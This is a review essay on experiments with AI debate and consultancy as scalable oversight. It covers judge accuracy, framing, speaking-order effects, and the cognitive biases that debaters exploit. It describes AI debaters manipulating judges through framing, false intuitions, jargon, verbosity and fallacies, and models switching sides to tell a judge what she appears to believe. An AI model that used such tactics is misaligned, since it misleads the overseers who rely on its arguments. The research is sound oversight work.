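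Framing works earlier, by determining what the judge considers relevant. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater who must show that a bridge is unsafe can choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The verdict may be right and every statement true, yet the judge leaves with an opinion about who is to blame, which nobody debated. An opponent arguing that the bridge is safe gains nothing by discussing the cause, unless that helps show the damage is minor.

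The critic in doubly-efficient debate likewise has no reason to challenge slightly biased probability estimates, because it wins only if an estimate is clearly off. With the constants in the protocol and a procedure as insensitive to error as possible, these biases are below 0.05 percentage points, and using them to reveal a single yes-or-no fact would take millions of steps. A debater can reveal such a fact much more easily in ordinary language, where one well-chosen example can suggest the cause of the damage. Holland and colleagues propose letting the critic challenge a bias that persists over many rounds, although this gives the judge more to check.

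An opponent has a reason to attack a frame that hurts its case, but it must do so before the judge has accepted the frame, and this takes turns it could use to present evidence. Kovařík and Carey note that framing and anchoring (the pull of whatever comes first) may give the first speaker an advantage in real debates, whereas in their model the last speaker has the advantage. If both debaters accept a frame, nobody will challenge it. Michael and colleagues worry about this in systems that answer users' own questions, where debaters might persuade a user to commit to a reading of the question that leads to an answer against the user's interests.

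### When no answer is agreed to be right

Kovařík and Carey measure a debate's error as the distance between its outcome and the true answer. This measure does not apply to a question such as whether a town should close its centre to cars, because people may accept the same facts but weigh trade, clean air and convenience differently. Someone who asks for a debate on it mainly wants to see the important considerations on each side in proportion. A debate that leaves out half of them has failed, even if the person would have reached the same decision anyway.

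Debaters usually aren't rewarded for giving a balanced picture or instructed to give one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), each debater was instructed to present the strongest evidence for its assigned side, use the judge's persona to its advantage, and treat winning, "not absolute honesty", as the primary objective. Researchers can at least check whether such debates lead judges to the right answer on factual claims, but questions of values have no answer key to show whether the winner benefited from what the other side failed to mention.

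A debate can also cover many considerations without giving them the right weight. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) compares AI-generated and human debates on the same questions by classifying the values each argument appeals to. The AI debates appeal to a broad range of values but differ from the human ones in how strongly they concentrate on a few values and how they carry values from turn to turn. In the paper's example, the human debate stays close to concern for everyone's welfare and concern for people one knows, while the AI debate spreads its appeals more widely. A wide spread could mean that the debate left little out, or that it gave minor considerations as much room as major ones. We can't tell which from the comparison, because human debates aren't a standard of balance.

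### Arguing for and against one's own beliefs

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether debaters argue better for what they believe, which might give a judge some protection. They collected 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question several times and in different wordings. They kept the 145 questions on which every model stayed consistent, and treated a model's consistent answer as its belief. They acknowledge that this is a fairly weak measure of belief.

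The models then argued against one another before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with three turns of about 200 words each. Before some debates, a model read a description of the judge and could then choose which position to defend. Carro and colleagues wrote these descriptions so that the judge would seem to disagree with the model. All four models abandoned their own position far more often with such a description than without one. Claude and Gemini did so more readily in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models in debate.

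A debater that chooses its side in this way tells the judge what she already seems to think. She hears the view it would otherwise have defended only if an opponent argues for it. In these experiments an opponent always did, because the rules assigned it the other position. The real judge was instructed to be objective and played no persona, so the study doesn't show whether adapting to the judge wins debates.

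Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess players use to estimate how likely one player is to beat another. All four models had higher ratings when they defended what they believed, and consultants also won more often when they did so. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Another possible explanation is that the judge tends to share the debaters' beliefs. A debater defending its own belief would then win more often even if its arguments were no better. The judge chose the same position in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whoever was arguing for it, and Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's own beliefs played a substantial part.

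The ratings of argument quality fit this explanation. Carro and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare the arguments that the same debater made for and against its own belief on a question. GPT-5-chat more often rated the arguments *against* the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold may take more elaborate arguments, as lying does for people, though they doubt that the comparison carries over to AI systems. GPT-5-chat's own biases may also have affected the ratings. Either way, a judge who took clarity and evidence as signs of sincerity would often have been wrong.

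Speaking order also mattered. In sequential debates, the second debater reads the first one's argument before writing its own and has the last word. Each pair of models held 290 such debates, so without an advantage the second speaker should have won about 145. In five of the six pairings, it won significantly more. By Kovařík and Carey's test, this advantage is a reason to distrust the verdicts, even though nobody knows the right answers. In Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates, neither debater saw the other's argument for the current round, and the judge read each pair of arguments in both orders.

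## Whether debate improves verdicts when debaters are prompted but not trained

Most debate experiments use people or untrained models as debaters, and their results seem contradictory. Debates between people did not help judges in 2022 but did in 2023. In 2024, one experiment with AI debaters found large gains, and another found little or none on many tasks. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the judge could see and what the researchers compared debate with.

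### People arguing about stories

Several experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In its hard subset, most readers who had only 45 seconds with the text chose the wrong answer, while readers without a time limit chose the right one. Experimenters keep only the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people debate such questions in one turn. They tried two turns in a second study. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Elasky and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that debate helps less when the judge can see the passage.

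Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, allowed longer debates and recruited experienced debaters. Twelve of their 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. A consultant had twice as much space, so judges could receive the same amount of text per round in both conditions. Judges could ask questions and stop whenever they liked.

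The judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. They needed fewer rounds in debates (an average of 2.7, versus 4) and saw less of the story (3.5%, versus 5.8%), so debate's advantage did not come simply from showing them more of the text. An opponent knows which passage will weaken the other side's case, whereas a judge facing a lone consultant has to guess what to ask for. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

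Mistakes in debates had other causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In a third, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so the other debater could not answer the argument that had just persuaded the judge. The holiday example from 2018 shows why stopping this early is risky.

The 10-point difference between debate and consultancy is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The two conditions also weren't fully comparable, because the researchers introduced consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates.

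When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and judges rated it worse at responding to its opponent. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

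Michael and colleagues concluded that greater skill makes debate more reliable and consultancy less so. But they compared only two kinds of debater, people and GPT-4, which differ in many ways besides skill.

### More persuasive debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested the same idea with many AI debaters of different strengths. They kept the hidden stories and created some of the stronger debaters by best-of-N sampling:

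1. A model writes N versions of its next argument, for example 16.
2. A second model, which has not read the story either, estimates which version the judge will find most persuasive.
3. Only that version enters the debate.

This selection does not require knowing the correct answer and works the same way for both sides. Like training, it favours whatever seems likely to win, but it is easier to do and leaves the model unchanged.

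The table shows judge accuracy in the two experiments with hidden stories. The last column gives measured or estimated accuracy for someone who can read the text.

| Judge and debaters | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael) | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael) | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
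| People judging GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 (Khan) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| GPT-4-Turbo judging itself, best of 16 (Khan) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

In the last row, debate closed about three fifths of the gap between a judge with no help and one who can read the story, while consultancy closed about an eighth.

Khan and colleagues then held a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four language models, and gave each two Elo ratings: one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. When two copies of a model debate, the judge's expected accuracy depends on the difference between these ratings:

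chance that the judge is right = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*g*/400)),

where *g* is the lead of the side with the right answer. With no lead, the judge is right 50% of the time. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and 200 points gives 76%. If better arguments raised both ratings equally, the judge would gain nothing. In the tournament, the lead grew as debaters became more persuasive, and a separate set of questions confirmed that judges were more accurate with stronger debaters.

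In debate, selecting for more persuasive arguments helped the side defending the right answer. When Khan's team did the same with consultants, who argue without an opponent, the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, and judges became less accurate. The team suggests that earlier training had already made the models good at arguing for the truth and bad at arguing against it, which left them more room to improve at defending wrong answers.

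This is the most encouraging result for debate without training, but part of the trend may be due to more capable models being better debaters, since the choice of language model affected persuasiveness more than best-of-N sampling did. When Kenton and colleagues raised N from 1 to 4, their debaters won more often, but judges did not become significantly more accurate. Across five debaters, they too found that stronger ones led to higher judge accuracy, but the effect was smaller, and it was clearer on tasks with a hidden text than on the others.

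Khan's team also tested human judges, training 30 people and keeping the 21 who performed best on measures that did not use the right answers. Letting these judges question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy. The judges were more accurate when they were more confident, so a user who can leave hard questions undecided could rely more on the remaining verdicts. Discarding every debate verdict in which the judge was less than 75% sure would leave 65% of the questions, and the judge would be right on 94% of them.

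### What the hidden text and the quotations contribute

When judges can't see the story, debaters can easily help them, because they learn something from almost any relevant quotation. When Kenton and colleagues gave judges the article, even the weakest judge did better than it did after a debate. Debate on these tasks partly replaces reading. That would be valuable if a judge had to decide about a million pages, but we learn little from these tasks about whether debate helps a judge who has read everything and still can't follow the reasoning.

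The quotations also protect the judge, because in Khan's experiment a program compares each one with the story and marks it as verified if it matches. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Khan's team concedes that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is right. The judge is therefore in nearly the same position as the judge in the roof case, where parties could withhold a report but not forge one.

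Some of Khan's additional results suggest that judges benefited more from the quotations the debaters found than from what the debaters said about them. According to Kenton and colleagues, judges who saw only the quotations did better than judges who saw both the quotations and the arguments. Extra rounds didn't help either. This doesn't make the second debater unnecessary, because the quotations came from two opponents who were each looking for the best evidence.

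For a mathematical proof or a research plan, there may be no passage to quote that the judge hasn't seen. The judge has the same material as the debaters and needs help understanding it. If debate works only by supplying quotations, it should not help in these cases.

### Beating a consultant or beating a judge alone

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate improves verdicts on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered mathematics, science, logic, general knowledge and image interpretation, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and up to four models of different strengths acted as judge.

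Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. Compared with a judge answering alone, the results on the text tasks with nothing hidden were much weaker:

| Judge | Debate compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

The second and third rows matter most for scalable oversight, because those judges were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. In both rows, debate had a small benefit at best.

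These results are compatible because a judge can do worse with an assigned consultant than with no help. Suppose a judge working alone is right 70% of the time. A consultant defending the right answer raises this to 90%, and one defending the wrong answer lowers it to 40%. If the consultant defends each answer half the time, the judge averages 65%. A debate that leaves her at 70% then beats consultancy by five points, even though she would do just as well without the debaters.

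Consultancy is still worth testing because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, that shows that an opponent limits the damage a misleading adviser can do. Judges must also do better with debate than they do alone to show that debate adds knowledge.

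Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges were better prepared to answer questions than to judge debates, because developers mostly train and test models on direct questions. The transcripts support this to some extent. Of 12 logic-puzzle debates that the strongest judge got wrong, 11 were wrong because of the judge's own faulty logic. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this.

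### When the debater chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues also studied open consultancy and open debate, in which the consultant or one of the debaters defends the model's own answer. For open debate, they reused the existing debates and identified the debater whose assigned answer matched the model's own choice.

The models chose the right answer on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images. A judge who accepted every answer the models chose would score 84% on the second group without supervising anything. Judges in open consultancy usually agreed with the consultant, whether or not it was right.

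An opposing debater made judges better at rejecting wrong answers, but also made them reject more right ones. These effects can cancel out in overall accuracy. As an invented example, suppose 84 of 100 answers are right. Without an opponent, the judge accepts 80 right answers and rejects 4 of the 16 wrong ones. With an opponent, she accepts 74 right answers and rejects 10 wrong ones. She is correct 84 times in both cases, but with an opponent she accepts 6 wrong answers instead of 12. Her verdicts may then be more useful for training, because fewer wrong answers would be rewarded.

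On the hidden-article tasks, open consultancy led to higher overall accuracy than open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either method, and weaker judges were less accurate with debate. When a model is usually right, an opponent that must always object mostly objects to right answers.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues removed this obligation by letting the critic agree. The judge saw the whole problem and decided whether the proposer's answer was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The judges were clearly weaker than the models they supervised. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own solved 62.5% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

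Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60.8% of answers are right, a judge who accepts all of them has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later added mathematics problems. The table gives each judge's macro-F1 in four conditions.

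| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
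| Maths | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the first four rows, debate clearly beat both consultancy and a judge who saw only the answer. So debate can help even when no evidence is hidden from the judge. The maths rows again show why the choice of baseline matters. With gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6 points but did no better than showing the judge only the answer. The proposer's defence had made the judge less accurate, and debate only reversed that loss.

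A commenter on the post objected that a judge can score higher on macro-F1 merely by dividing its verdicts more evenly. Elasky and colleagues then calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. A judge that guesses scores 50% on this measure, however often it says yes. Debate still beat consultancy by about 6 to 14 points in five of the eight rows, including gpt-oss on maths, so the gains don't come from the choice of measure.

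A faulty answer key can distort results more. In earlier tests on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The team traced this to unclear instructions and broken tests, which caused some valid programs to be marked wrong. Their automated review found at least one problem in 57% of the tasks.

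### Checking a critique or repeating it

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It isn't enough for the critic to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since this was true of every model they tested. On the programming tasks, neither the gpt-oss critic nor the smaller Qwen critic was better than its judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judge had nothing to gain from the critic's arguments.

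Second, the judge must check the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts on the logic and programming tasks and record how often the judge had done some checking of its own.

| Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three judges that debate helped | 78–98% | 88–100% | 97–100% | 91–100% |
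| gpt-oss 20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3 4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that didn't benefit from debate checked much less after a critic had spoken. No person verified Claude's classifications, but the drops in checking for gpt-oss are too large to be sampling noise.

Two programming problems show the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree of connected points whose branch sizes added up to a given total. With three points, the total can't be lower than 5, but the program rejected only totals below 3. A judge who saw only the answer went through the problem's examples and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the same judge tried three points with a total of 3, a case nobody had mentioned, and found the error.

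In the other, a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The critic identified this case, but the judge, gpt-oss 20B, replied that the program handled zero separately, which it did not, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Telling a judge to check everything does not reliably improve its verdicts. The original instructions for the programming tasks told the judge to work through an example and distrust the proposer's defence. In some debates where the proposer and critic both correctly approved a program, the 35B judge overruled them because of a bug it had invented. When the researchers removed these instructions, the 35B judge's consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.774, and the advantage of debate fell from 14 points to 7. Removing them made the gpt-oss judge worse. Kenton and colleagues also found that asking judges to reason before answering tended to reduce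 their accuracy or make no difference. A judge needs enough skill to check claims correctly, and a weak judge may do better to defer to a good critic.

Even the judges that checked may have relied heavily on the critic. With a helpful critic, their scores were within 3 points of the critic's. In the later post, Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. They suspect the judge was mostly approving whatever the critic said. The questions that mislead a critic are probably harder, which would explain some of the drop. The judge and critic also came from the same model family and may miss the same errors.

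If judges mainly adopt the critic's view, debate can raise them to the critic's level but not much above it. The results of replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model used for the critic fit this account. The judge's score when it saw only the answer rose from 0.661 to 0.801, but its score with debate hardly changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. The 35B judge with a critic therefore did slightly better than the 122B judge without one.

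The two conditions remain a hypothesis because the original study tested only five pairings. Both conditions held for the three pairings that debate helped and neither held for the other two, so the experiment can't show whether one condition alone would have been enough.

### One critique and no replies

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. For the three pairings that debate helped in the original study, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later exchanges on 94% to 99% of questions. A second consultant defending its own answer did not replace the independent check that the critic gave the judges. On the programming tasks, it did not significantly improve one judge's verdicts and made the other's worse.

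Khan's team and Kenton's team had also found that extra rounds made no difference. The theory behind debate, that further rounds reduce a dispute to something the judge can check, could still hold. In these experiments, the judge could often check the first objection directly, and the prompted models had never learned to use later turns well. The results are therefore weak evidence about long debates. For labeling a single answer, one critique may be enough.

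The same commenter objected that a critic free to agree with the proposer is just part of an elaborate grading system. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format isn't adversarial, so the experiment doesn't test whether debaters arguing opposite sides inform a judge.

The critics that were prompted but not trained seldom objected to correct answers. Such objections made up 1% to 2% of all critiques on the logic puzzles and 3% to 11% on the programming tasks. A judge could therefore treat any objection as evidence that something was wrong. A critic rewarded for defeating the proposer has reason to object to every answer, so the judge can rely only on the content of the objection.

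## How judges' biases and prior beliefs affect the verdict

When a judge assesses an objection on its content, her beliefs and reading habits affect her judgment. Some of her mistakes consistently favour one kind of argument, and a debater can learn to make that kind.

### Why more judges don't cure a shared mistake

Suppose judges are right 70% of the time in ordinary disputes, where they make their mistakes independently, but only 40% of the time in disputes where the wrong answer sounds like common sense. A panel that takes a majority vote then does better than a single judge in the ordinary disputes.

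| Judges voting | Panel right, ordinary disputes | Panel right, misleading disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 7 | 87% | 29% |

Having several judges vote removes many of their errors in ordinary disputes, because most of the judges rarely get the same question wrong. In misleading disputes, most of them make the same mistake, and the wrong side's chance of winning rises from 60% with one judge to 71% with seven.

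If only 5% of disputes are misleading, the seven judges are right 84% of the time and look reliable in a test. If debaters learn to make half of all disputes misleading, the judges' accuracy falls to 58%, although the judges themselves have not changed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar danger in safety research done by AI systems, where optimisation leaves mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

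Michael and colleagues found that in 29% of the mistaken verdicts after debates, the dishonest debater had appealed to a judge's false intuition. Rhetoric and style had swayed the judge in 8%. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates in which their strongest AI judge had chosen the wrong answer. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set that invites common misconceptions. In six of the debates, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater got the judge to accept a reading that suited its answer. In two more, it got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question.

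### Planning for mistakes nobody can locate

Developers can correct for a bias they know about. Geoffrey Irving, who was at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) by 2025, considered how a protocol might cope with errors that developers can't locate. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people answer at most a small share of questions wrongly, say 1%, but that nobody knows which ones.

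The protocol lets the critic replace the human answers to up to 1% of all possible questions with any answers it likes. The critic could pick exactly the questions that people get wrong, or others that would hurt the proposer more. So a proposer that can still win has an argument that would survive the real errors, wherever they are. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win exactly when such an argument exists.

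The critic's list of questions would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests using a saved copy of the critic instead, as in cross-examination. The judge asks the copy about one question at a time and checks a random sample of questions to make sure the copy doesn't reject too many. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance.

The assumption also depends on which set of questions the 1% refers to. If it refers to the questions people normally receive, debaters may steer every debate towards the 1% that people get wrong, so people could be wrong in every debate while the assumption still holds. If it refers to the questions that come up in debates, the developer can find out what those are by watching trained debaters, but has to assume that people answer almost all of them correctly, even though the debaters chose them in order to win.

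A reader of the post pointed out that the critic could use its whole allowance on the answers the proposer needs. If the critic can overturn the answers to 1% of 100,000 possible questions, it can overturn 1,000, including every answer in an argument that rests on 50. A true conclusion that depends on a few human judgements would then lose.

Another commenter asked how anyone could check the 1% figure without an answer key. One suggestion in reply was to have teams of experts spend longer on some of the questions. Another was to raise the allowance until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little. This second method finds the largest allowance that keeps debate useful, which may still be smaller than the share of questions that people get wrong.

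### Four ways to argue a detective case

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much a debater's manner of arguing can sway human judges. They used four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often thought guilty. Each gave an opening, an argument and a rebuttal. The judges had not read the stories, and the debaters had to keep to the facts in them.

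The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four manipulations. This gave them 64 manipulated debates, plus four plain ones, one for each story. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus if they named the culprit.

| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift towards its side, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Used more words and one extra supporting reason | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |
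| Anchoring | Built its later speeches around facts from the opening | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Jargon | Used legal or forensic-sounding language | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
| Fallacies | Relied on faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| All four together | | 8.6 (2.9 to 14.2) |

Only the combined effect is statistically significant. About 75 people judged each kind of manipulation, too few to show whether any single kind works or which works best. The verbose debater also had an extra reason to offer, so some of its gain may have come from better support for its case.

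The combined figure of 8.6 points is half the difference between two rates in the manipulated debates. Judges chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when the first speaker's case was manipulated, and 49.7% when the second speaker's was. In the plain debates, judges chose the first speaker's suspect 70.8% of the time, so manipulating the first speaker's case did not visibly help. But only 72 people judged plain debates, and a difference of four points could easily be chance.

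Liu and colleagues also screened the manipulated debates with six AI judges. They kept a debate only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and unscreened ones might have less effect. But a debater trained to win would also keep the manipulations that work, so the screening isn't unrealistic.

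The other side's speeches were the same as in the plain debate, so its rebuttal answered the original argument and couldn't point out the jargon or the false dilemma. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to these manipulations, but it doesn't test how well an opponent can counter them.

### What the judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, 55% of judges in manipulated debates reported some bias in the arguments, but so did 49% in plain debates. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side. Those judges had chosen that side's suspect less often than the others had (48% versus 63%), but some may have called the side biased because they had already rejected it. Neither experience judging debates nor familiarity with the particular bias reliably protected judges.

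Looking for physical evidence may have helped judges reach the right verdict. In one story, a thief's pointed heels left marks in a thick carpet. Of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence like this to explain their verdict, 29 named the right suspect, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Many of those 16 had noticed that an innocent colonel's suit had large pockets. The pattern didn't hold in every story, so Liu and colleagues treat it as an idea to test.

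Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is larger than the effect of any manipulation. But the speaking order never changed within a story, and each order was used in only two stories, so the apparent advantage of speaking first may come from differences between the stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another.

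Judges were right only about 52% of the time across all the debates, and they did no better in the plain debates. They gave no verdict beforehand, so we can't tell whether the debates helped them.

### What people believed before the debate

An experimenter who records only final verdicts may credit debate for accuracy that came from what the judges already knew. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight methods succeeding. They found that evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

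Carro, Mester and colleagues avoided this problem in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by asking each person the same question before and after a debate. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. For each development they wrote ten pairs, each with one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic, and half with a false one. The 507 participants were split across five conditions.

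Among people who read a debate and then answered alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). Among people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although they became more confident. In this experiment, debate changed far more beliefs from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

The 16-point gain may overstate the effect. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, while the other groups started at about 50%. If its low start was partly bad luck, its accuracy would probably have risen somewhat on a second attempt anyway. People in two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it. Their accuracy rose by 11 points in one group and 4 in the other, and neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. The average gain across the three groups is about 10 points.

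### Do corrections carry over to related questions?

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate corrects beliefs beyond the statement being debated. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed might read a debate about American policy towards them in the 1970s. The final question is about something else, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Learning the policy isn't enough to answer it, but a reader who has given up the general belief probably can.

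Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the related one. The researchers conclude that the benefit appears to transfer, since the final figure is almost the same as after an ordinary debate. But the test against chance gave a *p*-value of 1.0 after correction for multiple tests, so the result provides no significant evidence of transfer. It doesn't rule out transfer either, because the correction raises *p*-values, up to a maximum of 1.0. The 95% interval for the final accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, which covers anything from no benefit to a large one. The similarity to ordinary debates is just as uncertain, with an interval for the difference of about 14 points either way.

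The design also made transfer easier than usual. Each debater had to argue in line with either the true or the false general belief, so the debate on aviation policy was partly about whether supersonic aircraft existed. In a debate that lacked this rule, a debater could defend a false detail without addressing the general belief.

### Controversial subjects

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested debate on COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people have firmer opinions. They divided their judges into those with mainstream beliefs and those with sceptical ones. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, as it did for people in the 2026 experiment. The human judges gained less than Carro's did, but they started out more accurate and so had less room to improve.

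The two experiments' results differ more for AI judges. Rahman and colleagues gave some AI judges a persona with its own beliefs, and these judges were more accurate than either human judges or AI judges without a persona. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, AI judges with assigned beliefs were close to human accuracy. Carro and colleagues suggest that the difference may depend on how strongly an assigned belief overrides what a model learned in training.

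Rahman's debaters could also tailor their arguments to the judge's persona. Carro's team recorded the judges' beliefs but didn't show them to the debaters, so the gains in their 2026 experiment come from debates in which neither side could target a particular judge's misconceptions.

### Correct on average and still open to manipulation

Debate can improve judges' beliefs on average even if judges respond to manipulation. Suppose 45 out of 100 judges are right before a debate and 58 are right afterwards, and that a manipulative style moves 9 verdicts towards whichever side uses it. If only the wrong side uses it, 49 judges end up right, which removes most of the benefit. If only the correct side uses it, 67 end up right. If an experiment gives the style to each side equally often, the average is still 58. In Liu's experiment, the manipulations helped the culprit's accuser as often as the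 opposing debater, so they could shift verdicts without lowering average accuracy.

If both sides can use a technique equally well, such as writing at length or using jargon, its effects may cancel out. But a judge's false intuition favours one side's answer, so only that side can appeal to it. Equal skill doesn't remove this advantage, and the honest debater has to use some of its limited space to correct the intuition. False intuitions may therefore be a more serious problem than style, which would fit the causes of error that Michael and colleagues recorded.

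Debaters may also be able to choose which claims the judge decides. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. As Carro and colleagues describe this argument, the judge has to be reliable on the worst claims a debater can steer the debate towards. Carro and colleagues' own experiment used fixed statements, so it measured only average performance.

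### AI judges with and without assigned beliefs

The AI judges in the 2026 experiment usually knew the answers already. After a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (*p* = 0.044). The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% (*p* < 0.01), no better than guessing between the two statements. Changes in the other models were not significant, including a fall of about 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4. Debate helped Khan's AI judges much more, which may have been because they could not see the story in question and so had more to learn from the debate.

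To study mistaken beliefs, the researchers told some AI judges to hold a true or false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then changed as follows:

| Assigned belief | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91% | 93% | 92% | 75% |
| False | 13% | 8% | 11% | 21% |

Debate strengthened whichever belief the judge already had, while consultancy weakened it. This may be because a debate always contains an argument the judge is ready to accept, whereas a consultant defends only one statement, which contradicts the judge's belief half the time. Overall accuracy hardly changed after debate, because strengthening correct beliefs helped about as much as strengthening wrong ones hurt.

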